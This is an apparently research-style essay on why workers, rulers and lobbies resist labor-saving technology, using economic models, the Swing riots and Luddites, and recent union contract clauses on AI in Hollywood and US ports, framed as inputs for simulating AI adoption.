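In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) doubt that people who lose only income can explain why countries reject new technology. They find few cases in which such groups stopped a major economic change. They also point out that a group strong enough to block a machine could usually allow it and tax the profits. In their view, the groups that block new technology are those that have political power and expect to lose it as a result.

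They illustrate this with a monopolist who controls the government and can keep out a rival with better technology. The monopolist blocks the rival if

(q − s)R + M − sX > C

In this formula, q is the chance of staying in power after blocking the technology, and s is the chance of staying in power after letting it in, which is no higher than q. R is the income that comes with power. M is the monopolist's profit from the old technology, X is the most it could collect by taxing the rival, and C is the cost of blocking.

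Suppose R is 100, M is 20, X is 30 and C is 5. If the monopolist's power is safe in either case (q = s = 1), the left side is −10, which is less than 5. The monopolist lets the rival in because the tax is worth more than the old profit. Now keep the technology and profits the same, but suppose the monopolist has a 90 percent chance of keeping power after blocking (q = 0.9) and only a 60 percent chance after admitting the rival (s = 0.6). The left side rises to 32, and the monopolist blocks.

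A second model, from Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, which appeared as a journal article in 2006, shows that the relation between security and blocking isn't a straight line. A ruler lives off taxes and decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α (alpha). Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. The number μ (mu) measures how hard this is, and without the new technology the difficulty is γμ, where γ (gamma) is at least 1. A large γ means that adoption does a lot of damage to the ruler's position. The chance of staying in power is

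½ + μ with the new technology, and
½ + γμ − (α − 1) without it,

with both chances limited to between 0 and 1. The term α − 1 appears because citizens can get the technology by changing rulers. As long as neither limit applies, the ruler blocks when

γ > α + 3(α − 1)/(2μ)

If the technology raises output by 10 percent and γ is 2, the ruler blocks it when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.41. When μ is 0.1, the ruler has a 60 percent chance of staying in power either way. Blocking adds no security, so the ruler adopts the technology and taxes the larger output. When μ is 0.45, the ruler is nearly certain to stay in power either way and adopts it for the same reason. Blocking is most likely between these extremes, where the ruler controls the country but might lose control. If the technology raises output by 20 percent and γ is still 2, the ruler does not block it at any value of μ.

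Acemoglu and Robinson use the theory to explain the spread of railways. In 1850, the United States had 14,518 kilometers of track, Britain 9,797 and Germany 5,856, while the Russian Empire had 501 and the Habsburg Empire 1,357. British and German landowners expected to stay powerful as industry grew, but the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared that industrial growth would bring political change, or even revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation of why these fears differed speculative.

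Foreign threats can discourage rulers from blocking technology, because a ruler who keeps it out risks invasion by a country that has adopted it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Russia's rulers became more willing to industrialize after their defeat in the Crimean War, and why attitudes in Japan changed under American pressure. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that the military value of AI would discourage governments from restricting it. The threat matters most for AI that armies can use; a rule that keeps human cashiers in supermarkets, for example, would hardly affect a country's defenses.

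Under this model, governments would probably rarely block AI, because the expected gain in output is large, elections are competitive in many countries, and rivals abroad are working on the same technology. AI might also strengthen a ruler's position, for instance through surveillance, which would put γ below 1 and remove the motive for blocking. However, all citizens in the model benefit equally from new technology, and none loses a job. A government that fears the votes of displaced workers may instead have to restrict AI to stay in office.

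In a further version of the model, rulers also receive income that doesn't grow with technology, such as rents from land or natural resources. The larger this income, the more likely they are to block new technology. As the economy grows, this income matters less relative to tax revenue, so once a ruler starts adopting, that ruler and all later ones continue. If AI politics worked this way, delay would happen mostly at the start, and a simulation would need a barrier that disappears after the first adoption.

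### Why winners may fail to buy off losers

If automation raises total output, the winners can in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In the economy where output rises from 100 to 110, suppose that wages are equal, 90 percent of households each own a fifth of the average amount of capital, and the remaining 10 percent own the rest. Each household in the majority loses 2, while each rich household's income rises from 388 to 506, a gain of 118. There are nine losers for every winner, so each winner could pay 18 to cover their losses in full and still be 100 better off.

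A deal to compensate workers for automation can fail because the payment comes after the machines are installed. Before a port's owner installs automatic cranes, the dockworkers can strike, so the owner is willing to promise them pay for life. Once the cranes run without them, a strike no longer stops the port, and the owner saves money by breaking the promise. Workers who foresee this will refuse the cranes. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers face the same problem, because nobody can credibly promise to compensate them after they lose the power to enforce the promise.

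Displaced workers who keep their political power are in a better position, because they can still vote and, if they form a majority, tax the owners of machines every year. A union whose only strength is its members' control of the work should insist on payment in advance or court-enforceable guarantees, which some dockworkers' unions have obtained. The theory therefore predicts more resistance where workers have strong control over their workplace but little influence over the state. If AI makes strikes ineffective in many occupations at once, promises of later compensation lose credibility in all of them.

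Giving workers shares before the machines arrive would avoid the problem, since they would already own their part of the profits. In the example, a household with 20 percent of the average capital would need less than 24 percent to keep its income at 68 when output reaches 110. *Resolving the automation paradox* mentions Norway, which invests its oil revenue in a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Firms may not offer shares voluntarily because, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out, each would bear the full cost but receive only a fraction of the extra demand from better-paid workers.

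Money may not settle every objection to automation. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines whether the value people find in work, apart from pay, helps explain why many who would gain from redistribution vote for right-wing populists. In the economy with an output of 200, a payment of 40 restores the income of a worker who has lost all wages. If she would give up 20 of income to have a job rather than only a check, the payment has to be 60. A simulation that compensated her only for lost wages would then underestimate the payment needed to win her consent.

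### Revolt, redistribution and repression

Workers who can't win a vote or a contract may still be able to threaten disorder. In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu and colleagues model a state that serves the owners of capital. A worker who stays out of a revolt receives her wage, w. One who joins receives b − c if the revolt succeeds and −c if it fails, where b is a reward that grows with the income from capital and c is the cost of taking part. The revolt succeeds if enough workers join. Nobody knows exactly how many that is, but each worker has a rough idea.

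The solution to games of this kind is that the revolt succeeds whenever the share of potential rebels it needs is below 1 − (w + c)/b. If taking part costs nothing, this threshold equals

1 − λ / [β(1 − λ)]

where λ is again labor's share of income and β (beta) sets the size of the reward. With β = 2, the threshold is 25 percent when labor's share is 60 percent, 50 percent when it is 50 percent, and 79 percent when it is 30 percent. The risk of a successful revolt is therefore highest in the economy with a labor share of 30 percent, where the household with an income of 88 was glad to consent. As a voter, that household compared its new income with its old one. A potential rebel compares wages with a reward that grows as the owners of capital become richer. Whether people judge AI by their own past income or by the income of its owners thus decides whether a boom calms resistance or strengthens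 it.

Each firm ignores the effect of its own automation on the risk of revolt, so firms together automate more than capital owners as a group would want. The state can respond by limiting automation, taxing incomes to fund a public good that rebels would lose, or suppressing the revolt by force. Redistribution costs more as automation increases, because a larger grievance requires a larger payment. Repression costs a fixed share of output at any level of automation. As capital accumulates, repression becomes cheaper than redistribution, and the state can then permit more automation.

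In the long run, this model ends in repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, capital owners eventually support a coup. Acemoglu and colleagues find historical examples of both repression and compensation. When miners in Mexico feared that machines would displace them, the state used force, whereas US authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 with new forms of compensation.

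The result assumes that owners of capital control the state and that workers live only from wages. Under these assumptions, job losses could rise and resistance with them, and deployment could then speed up because the state had suppressed the opposition. A model that simply links job losses to restrictions would miss this possibility. If the state could remove the risk of revolt entirely, it would want more automation than firms choose by themselves, since that would reduce labor's share of income and raise the return on capital.

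### What a regulator should do

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how quickly a regulator should let a promising but possibly dangerous technology spread. Their regulator wants the best result for society and learns about the dangers of misuse over time. The best policy is usually to adopt slowly at first and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates. Firms adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage they might cause. A single rule for all industries helps but generally doesn't achieve the best result, since the dangers differ between them.

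This is policy advice, so a modeler who used it to forecast policy would be assuming that governments follow it. The political theories give reasons to doubt that. A well-organized profession may win protection for tasks where AI would do little harm, while a dangerous use that eliminates no jobs attracts no organized opposition. The two approaches can also differ on the effect of faster progress. If potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, Acemoglu and Lensman's regulator should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. In Roy and Saha's election model and Acemoglu and Robinson's model of rulers, a more productive technology is more likely to be permitted.

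### Whether politics could stop a takeoff

Carvalho argues that an AI takeoff may fail for political reasons. According to the theories about voters and rulers, this would require a group that expects to lose from AI, can stop it, and doesn't trust any offer of compensation. These conditions are easiest to meet early, when AI has already moved income from wages to capital but has added little to output, as in the example of the economy that grows from 100 to 110. Once a country gets past this stage, most of its voters may favor AI.

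The effect also depends on what the group blocks. In Jacobs and Zamparelli's model, voters choose how much automation the economy uses, which corresponds to deployment in a growth simulation. A limit on deployment would stall capability growth only if investors expected the limit to last and saw no prospect of selling AI abroad.

The theories also allow for late resistance. If wages follow the path in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, most workers have no reason to object until machines do most tasks, and by then they may have lost the ability to strike. They would still be able to vote or threaten revolt. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the owners of capital eventually respond to the threat of revolt with repression, and automation continues until workers have no tasks left.

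## Machine-breaking, lobbies and the spread of past technologies

Job losses slow automation only if displaced workers resist and their resistance reduces the use of machines. Few studies measure either step. The best-documented case of displaced workers resisting is a wave of riots on English farms that began in 1830. To study whether resistance reduces the use of machines, economists have compared how 20 technologies spread through 23 countries over two centuries.

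### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husk. English farm laborers did this by hand in winter and earned up to half their winter income from it. In 1786, Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine that made each worker about five times as productive with horse power and ten times with water power. Early machines were expensive and unreliable, so few farmers bought one before 1810. After that, prices fell and the machines spread faster.

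Laborers in Kent began to riot in August 1830. Over the next two years, more than 3,000 riots broke out across 45 counties, with arson, looting and attacks on the authorities. Farmers received threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing", after whom the riots were named. Between August and December 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, examined whether threshing machines caused the riots. To find where farmers had used the machines, they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them and added machines listed in agricultural surveys. They compared these locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 percent of parishes without a known machine and in 26.1 percent of parishes with one.

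This comparison could mislead because farmers who expected trouble may not have bought machines, which would hide part of the effect. Some other feature of a parish could also have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. The two kinds of parish were similar in population density, poor relief, the share of people working in agriculture and pre-1830 unrest. If soil affected the riots only through the machines, then the machines caused the difference in riots between light and heavy soils.

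Each additional machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots according to this method, which economists call instrumental variables. A simple regression that controls for parish features gives fewer than 0.4. Voth and Caprettini give several reasons for the gap in *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), an earlier version of the study they revised in 2019. Newspapers missed most machines, which lowers the simple regression's estimate. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had recorded a machine in only 36 of them. The soil method also measures the effect in places that bought machines because their land suited wheat, and many laborers there depended on threshing.

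The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The larger estimate, 6.4 riots per machine, can't hold for every machine. The data contain about 600 machines, so it would imply about 3,800 riots, more than the roughly 3,000 that took place.

Threshing machines also increased other kinds of unrest. Parishes with more of them had more riots in which nobody attacked a machine. Many rioters demanded higher wages, and many farmers agreed to a minimum wage. A simulation that counted only attempts to ban or destroy machines would miss these demands for compensation.

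### Other jobs for displaced workers

Caprettini and Voth also split the parishes by their distance from 15 manufacturing centers. In the half closer to a center, the effect of a machine on riots was a third as large as in the half farther away. They suggest that laborers near a growing town could leave for another job instead of rioting, an option that those in remote parishes lacked. The effect was also larger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. They call both findings suggestive because they rest on simple regressions, as the soil method was too imprecise for the smaller groups.

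The finding about towns qualifies Roy and Saha's theory that displaced workers spread resistance by competing for jobs elsewhere. Parishes that workers could leave more easily had less unrest, but the study does not measure how the workers' arrival affected wages or politics in the towns.

In a simulation, the same number of lost jobs should therefore produce less resistance when other work is available. A modeler might cut resistance to a third where displaced workers can easily find jobs, but would have to remove this reduction as AI took over the other jobs. English laborers displaced by the threshing machine could move to factories that needed workers, but an office worker displaced by AI has no such option if AI is also displacing people in the occupations she could move to.

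### Fewer machines after the riots

The government reacted slowly, then sent in the army. A special commission passed 252 death sentences. The return of farm work in the spring of 1831 also did much to reduce the unrest.

Although the state defeated the rioters, farmers seem to have bought fewer machines in places where riots had occurred. Voth and Caprettini looked for threshing and mowing machines in newspaper advertisements from eight years between 1832 and 1853. They compared rural parishes by their distance from the nearest machine that rioters had broken. A parish at an average distance had adopted 42 percent more labor-saving machines than a parish where the attacks took place. In the ten years after the riots, parishes at an average distance also had a third more inventors with patents.

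These results are weaker than the evidence that machines caused riots. Voth and Caprettini controlled for earlier adoption and other features of the parishes, but they did not use soil to separate causation from correlation. Farmers near an attack may also have avoided advertising a machine they still owned. The results do not appear in the main text of the published article. They are, however, consistent with the historian Eric Hobsbawm's 1952 statement that threshing machines never returned on the old scale.

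If the effect is real, riots slowed the adoption of threshing machines even without a change in the law. Farmers had to consider that laborers might burn their barns, so a threshing machine became more expensive to own. A simulation could represent this by raising the cost of replacing a worker after unrest, then letting the increase fade over decades.

### The Luddites

The Luddites had less success. Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North attacked machines in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire, knitters broke stocking frames, often in disputes over pay and the quality of goods rather than over new technology. In Yorkshire, the croppers, skilled workers who finished woolen cloth with heavy hand shears, destroyed frames that did the same work mechanically. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government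 sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. In January 1813, the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

Mechanical shears spread in Yorkshire despite the Luddite attacks. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), quotes figures showing that their number rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. Of 3,378 shearmen, 1,170 had no work at all. The Luddites may still have delayed some purchases, since these totals can't show how many more machines there would have been without the attacks.

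One possible reason for the different outcomes is that mill owners had more to gain from machines than farmers did. Threshing oats and barley by hand remained cheaper than using a machine. English parishes also had to support their own poor, largely at local property holders' expense, so a farmer who dismissed his threshers might have to pay for their relief. A mill owner who did without machines risked losing his customers to a competitor in another town.

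### Why governments took the side of machines

Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often sided with workers because they feared unrest and gained little from labor-saving machines. In his account, British governments changed sides after merchants and manufacturers, who profited from machines, gained political influence and competition between states made falling behind in technology more dangerous than riots at home.

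The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), puts more weight on the contest between interest groups. People who lose from a profitable machine can't stop it in the market, so they turn to laws, guild rules or violence. They win if they have enough influence over the state. In continental Europe, guilds often used such influence to keep new methods out of their trades. In Britain, guilds had become weak, and the property owners who controlled Parliament had little to lose from machines and often stood to gain.

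Both explanations fit a resolution that Lancashire magistrates passed in 1779, after riots against cotton machinery. The magistrates declared that destroying the machines in Britain would only move them to another country. Both explanations also fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that a ruling group blocks a technology when it fears for its own power, since British landowners did not fear that shearing frames would threaten theirs.

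In a simulation based on Frey's account, a government's tolerance of resistance would depend on how much unrest it expects and how far ahead its foreign rivals are. One based on Mokyr's would need to measure how much influence winners and losers have over the state. Neither book gives values for these variables. Frey points out that workers today have political rights that the Luddites lacked, so he does not assume that governments will keep supporting mechanization.

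### Lobbies and the spread of 20 technologies

Economists who write about political barriers to technology have mostly relied on historical examples like these. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) tests for such barriers across many countries. Nobody has measured lobbying over two centuries, so the paper looks for a pattern that lobbying should leave in the data.

Their theory begins with a company that sells an old technology and wants legislators to make a new one more expensive. Buyers choose the new technology if

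d × (p_old/p_new)^α > 1

Here d is how much more the new technology produces with the same amount of equipment, p_old and p_new are the prices of the two kinds of equipment, and α (alpha), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to more equipment. At α = 0.5, a rule that doubles the price of the new equipment keeps buyers with the old technology only if the new technology is less than about 41 percent more productive. If its advantage is larger, the old company has no reason to pay for the rule.

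If the new technology is only slightly better, the company can offer legislators a payment C. They accept if

C ≥ 2b(1 − β) + S

where b is the value of one period in office, β (beta) reflects their chance of staying in office after imposing the rule, and S is the cost of getting past courts and other institutions. The 2 stands for the two later periods in which they could still hold office. Suppose b is 10 and S is 1. A military government whose survival doesn't depend on the rule (β = 1) would accept a payment of 1, while elected legislators with β = 0.9 would want at least 3.

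Lobbies should therefore slow a technology only when it has a close predecessor and politicians are easy to influence. Comin and Hobijn sorted the technologies they studied by how much they improved on their predecessors. Steamships had a close predecessor, since even in 1893 they were only about 20 percent faster than the best sailing ships. Bessemer steel had no close predecessor, since the older method took about two weeks to make 50 pounds of steel, while a Bessemer converter made five tons in half an hour. Comin and Hobijn grouped cars, telephones and aircraft with steamships, and telegraphs and personal computers with Bessemer steel.

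Comin and Hobijn compare military rule's effect on the spread of steamships with its effect on the spread of Bessemer steel, and attribute the difference to lobbying. General harm to business under military governments would slow every technology, but if lobbies were the cause, military rule would slow steamships more than Bessemer steel.

A draft of the same study, Comin and Hobijn (2006), illustrates the method with railways. In China, boats already carried freight on rivers and canals, so rail freight had a close predecessor. Boat owners and officials who profited from shipping rice by water opposed the railways. Opponents blew up bridges, and officials refused permits. By the end of the nineteenth century, China had 829 kilometers of track. Portugal was about as undemocratic, but Comin and Hobijn classify it as having no navigable rivers. It had almost three times as much track as China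 on about a hundredth of the land. Belgium had canals and one of Europe's most democratic governments, and it built railways quickly. Three countries can differ in many other ways, so the study also needs its statistical comparison.

That comparison uses four measures of how easily companies can influence politicians: democracy, military rule, the independence of the legislature and the effectiveness of the courts. The published version, *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009), reports that each had a significantly larger effect on technologies with a competing predecessor. In the 2006 draft, the coefficient for military rule is −1.00. For technologies measured in logarithms, this means military rule lowered the use of a technology with a close predecessor by about 63 percent relative to its effect on other technologies.

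Among technologies with a predecessor, the working paper attributes 50 percent of the observed variation in adoption to lobbies. This is variation between countries at a given time, so it doesn't mean that lobbies halved the speed of adoption. The calculation is also unclear, because it divides a "dispersion" of 0.46 by a variance of 0.9. If the dispersion is a standard deviation, the share is closer to a quarter.

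Some of the results are also fragile. When Comin and Hobijn allowed for permanent differences between countries in how each group of technologies spread, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and were no longer statistically significant, though the effect of an independent legislature remained.

The lobbies in the theory are companies, which is a larger problem for a study of labor resistance. Comin and Hobijn note that industrial robots are the only labor-saving technology in their data, and they class robots as having no close predecessor. Their method assumes that lobbies can't slow such technologies, so it can't show whether workers have slowed the spread of robots.

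Democracy may even have the opposite effect when workers are the ones seeking protection. In Comin and Hobijn's theory, elected legislators risk their seats by protecting an old company at the public's expense. If displaced workers with votes want protection, legislators might instead risk their seats by refusing it. Jacobs and Zamparelli's theory predicts that a democracy with concentrated wealth will automate less than the market would. A modeler who applied Comin and Hobijn's result for democracy to automation could therefore get the direction of the response wrong.

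### Putting the estimates into a simulation

The Swing study allows a rough calculation of how strongly unrest responds to machines. At the average values in the data, 1 percent more machines led to 0.07 percent more riots according to the simple regression and 1.3 percent more according to the soil method. At these elasticities, doubling the number of machines would raise the number of riots by about 7 percent on the first estimate and about 130 percent on the second. A modeler would have to run the simulation across this whole range.

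The 30 percent reduction in machines after the riots could serve as a test value for the second link. It covers about two decades of adoption in the places where rioters had broken machines. Some of the missing machines may have gone to other parishes, so the national reduction could have been much smaller.

The timing of the riots is harder to apply to AI simulations. Threshing machines began to spread quickly after 1810, but the riots came twenty years later, after bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. A twenty-year political lag would be longer than the whole takeoff in most of Davidson's runs. But the lag in England may have been long because the machines spread slowly, and laborers might have rebelled sooner if they had lost their winter work within two or three years.

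Most past technologies spread slowly. According to *Technology Diffusion Study by Diego A. Comin and Bart Hobijn* (2008), the average country took 47 years to adopt a typical technology, with wide variation. In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that adoption had become much faster since the Second World War. Neither study covered a technology that could take over a large share of all work within a decade, so applying their estimates to AI extrapolates far beyond the data.

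The loss of work was also narrow. Yorkshire had a few thousand croppers. Farm laborers were the largest occupational group in most English counties, but the threshing machine replaced only one of their winter tasks, leaving them the harvest work. If AI displaced workers in many occupations at once, they might form a larger coalition, or they might be too divided to agree on a demand.

Hardly any of the Luddites or Swing rioters could vote, so their actions don't show how quickly an elected legislature would respond to job losses. But the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck argue that the Swing riots helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more people the vote, though not farm laborers. A simulation that fixed workers' capacity to organize at the start would leave out such changes to the political system.

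## What union contracts restrict: film, ports and public services

English farm laborers in 1830 had no legal way to bargain over threshing machines, but unions today can negotiate limits on machines and ask an arbitrator or a court to enforce them. The wording of these limits matters to a simulation because two clauses that attract similar headlines can affect deployment very differently, as when one forbids a machine and the other only requires the employer to tell the union about it. Some of the most detailed clauses come from Hollywood and from ports on the US East and Gulf Coasts.

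### What the screenwriters won in 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents people who write for US film and television. Its members went on strike on May 2, 2023, after talks with the studios failed, and the two sides reached a tentative agreement on September 24, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The dispute covered pay, benefits and generative AI, which many writers feared would make their profession obsolete. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the guild demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that it not supply source material for them, and that nobody train it on scripts covered by the contract. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios thought it was too early to settle such questions and preferred to wait until 2026.

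The contract text published by WGA (2023) still lets studios generate scripts with AI. The studios agree that AI is not a "writer", because it is not a person, and that its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and similar work. The contract mainly controls what a studio owes the person who works on an AI-generated script afterward.

Film contracts set a lower minimum fee for a rewrite than for a new screenplay. Without a special rule, a studio could have AI write a draft and then hire a writer at the rewrite rate. Under the 2023 agreement, the studio must tell the writer that the draft came from AI and pay at least the full screenplay minimum, plus a supplement for writers who start without earlier material. The AI draft does not reduce the writer's screen credit or the rights writers keep in original stories. A second writer hired to revise the first writer's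 version gets the ordinary rewrite fee.

Suppose a new screenplay costs 100, a rewrite costs 40 and an AI draft costs nothing. Hiring a writer to revise an AI draft would save the studio 60, but the rule makes the studio pay the writer the full 100, so it saves nothing. If software could write scripts that needed no human revision, the studio could save the whole 100, because the rule applies only when it hires a writer. The clause therefore removes the incentive for partial automation but not for complete automation. In a simulation, it would hold deployment down until software could do the whole job, and then allow a sudden jump.

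Studios have other reasons to keep a writer on the project. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, and the agreement lets a studio reject any use of AI that might endanger its copyright. The guild could also demand a stricter rule once AI-written scripts become practical.

Writers and studios each gained a right to refuse AI as a writing tool. A writer needs the studio's consent to use it, and a studio cannot make a writer use writing software such as ChatGPT. The studio can still require software that doesn't write, such as a plagiarism detector. If writers who choose to use AI with the studio's consent work faster and get more jobs, their colleagues may feel pressure to use it too, and the contract does not prevent that.

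The guild won no restriction on AI training. Fortune noted that studios could still train AI on scripts they owned, and both sides reserved their legal rights. The studios agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, at the guild's request, to discuss their current and planned uses of AI.

### Writers and actors in 2026

The writers' next contract, dated April 4, 2026, kept these terms and added one. A studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to another company to train a commercial AI system that is open to the public (WGA, 2026). The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, including payment to writers, "if any". The duty applies only if the studio receives payment and the other company is not an affiliate, so a studio that trained its own system would not have to give notice.

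The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* judged that the change made licensing only slightly more burdensome. The guild may have used its bargaining power for other things. Studios' contributions to the writers' health fund rose from 13 percent of pay to 16.25 percent, and most minimum fees rose 1.5 percent in the first year, compared with 5 percent in 2023. The sides settled almost a month before the old contract expired, so the writers did not strike.

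SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also went on strike in July 2023 and suspended the strike on November 9. Its members worried about digital replicas of particular actors and about "synthetics", which look like real people but don't imitate anyone in particular. The contract that ended the strike required producers to notify the union and bargain over any synthetic they wanted to use.

The 2026 agreement adds a declaration by producers that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the picture, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers must show this value in comparison with a digital replica of a human actor, and they accept a strict schedule for notice and bargaining. Lower cost alone might not meet this standard, since the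 value must be to the picture, but an arbitrator would have to decide. Better synthetics would meet it more easily, so this protection may weaken as AI improves.

The studios had resisted fixed rules for a technology with little history of use, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. The compromise left them flexibility, and the union hopes that negotiation and arbitration will discourage synthetics. Much depends on the cost of breaking the agreement. If a human actor costs w, a synthetic costs s, the union wins a claim with probability p and the damages are D, then a producer gains from ignoring the rules when

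w − s > p × D

Suppose w is 100, s is 10 and p is 0.8. If damages equaled the actor's fee, the producer would save 90 and expect to pay 80, for an expected gain of 10 from breaking the rules. If damages were 150, the producer would expect to pay 120 and would do better to comply. The 2026 agreement makes the higher figure possible by allowing the union to seek more than the fee a human would have earned.

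Another new term bars producers from using an actor's digital replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Without this rule, producers could keep filming with replicas, and striking actors would have little left to withhold, like dockworkers at an automated port. The rule preserves organizing capacity, at least for actors the contract covers.

From July 2027, producers will also need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. The previous contract did not require this consent. Producers must now pay at least the rate for a day's work to use an existing replica that an actor supplies. As in the writers' contract, they must give notice of paid licenses for AI training. Members ratified the agreement with 91.4 percent in favor, Screen Daily reported.

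Advertising contracts charge producers for using synthetic performers. Under the 2025 commercials agreement, a producer who uses one alongside at least one human principal performer on camera must pay 1.5 times the fee an actor earns for a recording session, plus pension and health contributions (DLA Piper, 2025). The union, SAG-AFTRA, presented such terms as a way to "remove economic advantages" of synthetic performers. Because the charge is a multiple of the session fee rather than a fixed dollar amount, it rises whenever human actors get a raise. Producers must still pay it even if generating a synthetic performer costs nothing.

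### Full and partial automation at the ports

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. From October 1 to 3, 2024 (Progressive Railroading, *Longshoremen ratify 6-year contract with USMX*, 2025), about 45,000 of them went on strike. They returned after employers agreed to raise top pay by 62 percent over six years, but the two sides left automation to be settled by January 15, 2025. The union feared that semi-automated cranes would replace its members, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune (2025) also reported that the union and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), reached a deal on automation in January, and that almost 99 percent of voting members approved the contract in February.

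The ban on full automation predates the strike. The previous contract prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment and allowed partial automation only with protections for workers (S&P Global, 2023). The new contract kept the ban and made the conditions for partial automation more detailed.

USMX's *Master Contract*, signed on March 11, 2025, bars employers from developing a fully automated terminal or using fully automated equipment to handle containers before the contract expires on September 30, 2030. It defines full automation narrowly, as "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal where software moved every container but a person occasionally intervened might not qualify. A separate clause prohibits remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers between a ship and the dock.

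Other equipment has to go through a procedure before the employer may buy it:

- The employer notifies the union and describes the equipment, its likely effects and the number of people needed to run it. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree.
- If they fail, a national committee with three members from each side has 30 days to resolve the remaining issues.
- If the committee also fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must issue a binding award within 30 days after the arbitration ends.

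The procedure therefore takes at most 210 days plus the arbitration hearings, unless both sides agree to extend it. The union can't block the equipment just by refusing to agree, although an arbitrator might side with the union. Because the employer has to finish the procedure before buying the machine, the delay adds to the time needed to order and install it. This part of the contract resembles a fixed friction of seven months or more, since the deadlines don't depend on how many jobs the machine would eliminate.

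The rules for yard cranes, which stack containers on land, have a more lasting effect. The contract allows remote operation, but on newly installed cranes the operator must control both vertical and horizontal movements, and each crane must have at least one operator whenever the terminal serves trucks and ships at the same time. Suppose a yard has 20 such cranes and the technology would let one person supervise four. The terminal would need only five operators, but the contract would require at least 20 whenever it served trucks and ships together. An economist counting remote cranes would record deployment, even though the contract still protects the operator's task.

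If an independent audit finds that an operator has introduced technology in breach of the contract, the operator pays $10,000 a day into a fund for dockworkers, or $3.65 million over a full year. The top basic wage has been $54 an hour since October 1, 2026, or about $112,000 for 2,080 hours. A year's penalty equals the basic pay of about 32 such workers, before overtime and benefits. An operator could pay the penalty and still profit from a machine that replaced 100 workers. But if the operator is found in violation and won't acknowledge it, the union can refuse to work, and a stopped terminal could cost far more than the fine.

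These provisions do not match the union's description of the contract as "full protection against automation" in the ILA announcement of the signing. The law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *Strike Averted*, is closer to the contract's text. It describes protection for current jobs and a framework for semi-automated cranes, which the parties expect to create new jobs. The contract also commits both sides to finding a way to verify how many jobs new technology creates, but it does not promise a particular number.

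### Two bargains from 1960

The shipping container was an earlier technology that saved labor on the docks. Longshoremen had handled cargo piece by piece, but other workers could pack a container far from the port. In 1960, unions on both coasts accepted the change in return for money.

In New York, the union and the shipping companies submitted part of their dispute to a three-member board chaired by Emanuel Stein. The current port contract reproduces the board's award. For every ton of cargo in containers that outside workers loaded or unloaded, the companies had to pay 35 cents on conventional ships, 70 cents on partly converted ships and $1 on ships mainly fitted for containers. From October 1961, the union could ask for a new rate if the impact of containers on job opportunities had substantially increased, and the companies could ask for one if there had been no such impact or if it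 had substantially decreased.

This contract is a real example of endogenous resistance, because the price of using the technology could rise with job losses and fall if they did not occur. The arrangement also gave both sides a reason to measure displacement. A modeler could represent it as a levy on each automated task, which the parties periodically revise according to how many jobs have disappeared.

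The port contract still includes the original $1-a-ton royalty, but US prices have risen about tenfold since 1960, so it is worth roughly a tenth of what it was. The contract also lists further royalties of $1 a ton that took effect in 1971 and 1977. By 2015, most carriers paid a combined $5.10 a ton in royalties and related charges. The union and the employers agreed to cut this to 55 cents on Caribbean cargo at certain southern ports, because carriers using union labor were struggling to compete on some routes at the higher rate.

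On the West Coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association in October 1960. Employers gained the right to introduce machines and drop old work rules, including some that required more workers than a job needed. In return, they paid about $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. They also promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen because of machines. Casual workers and young people who might have become longshoremen had no comparable guarantee.

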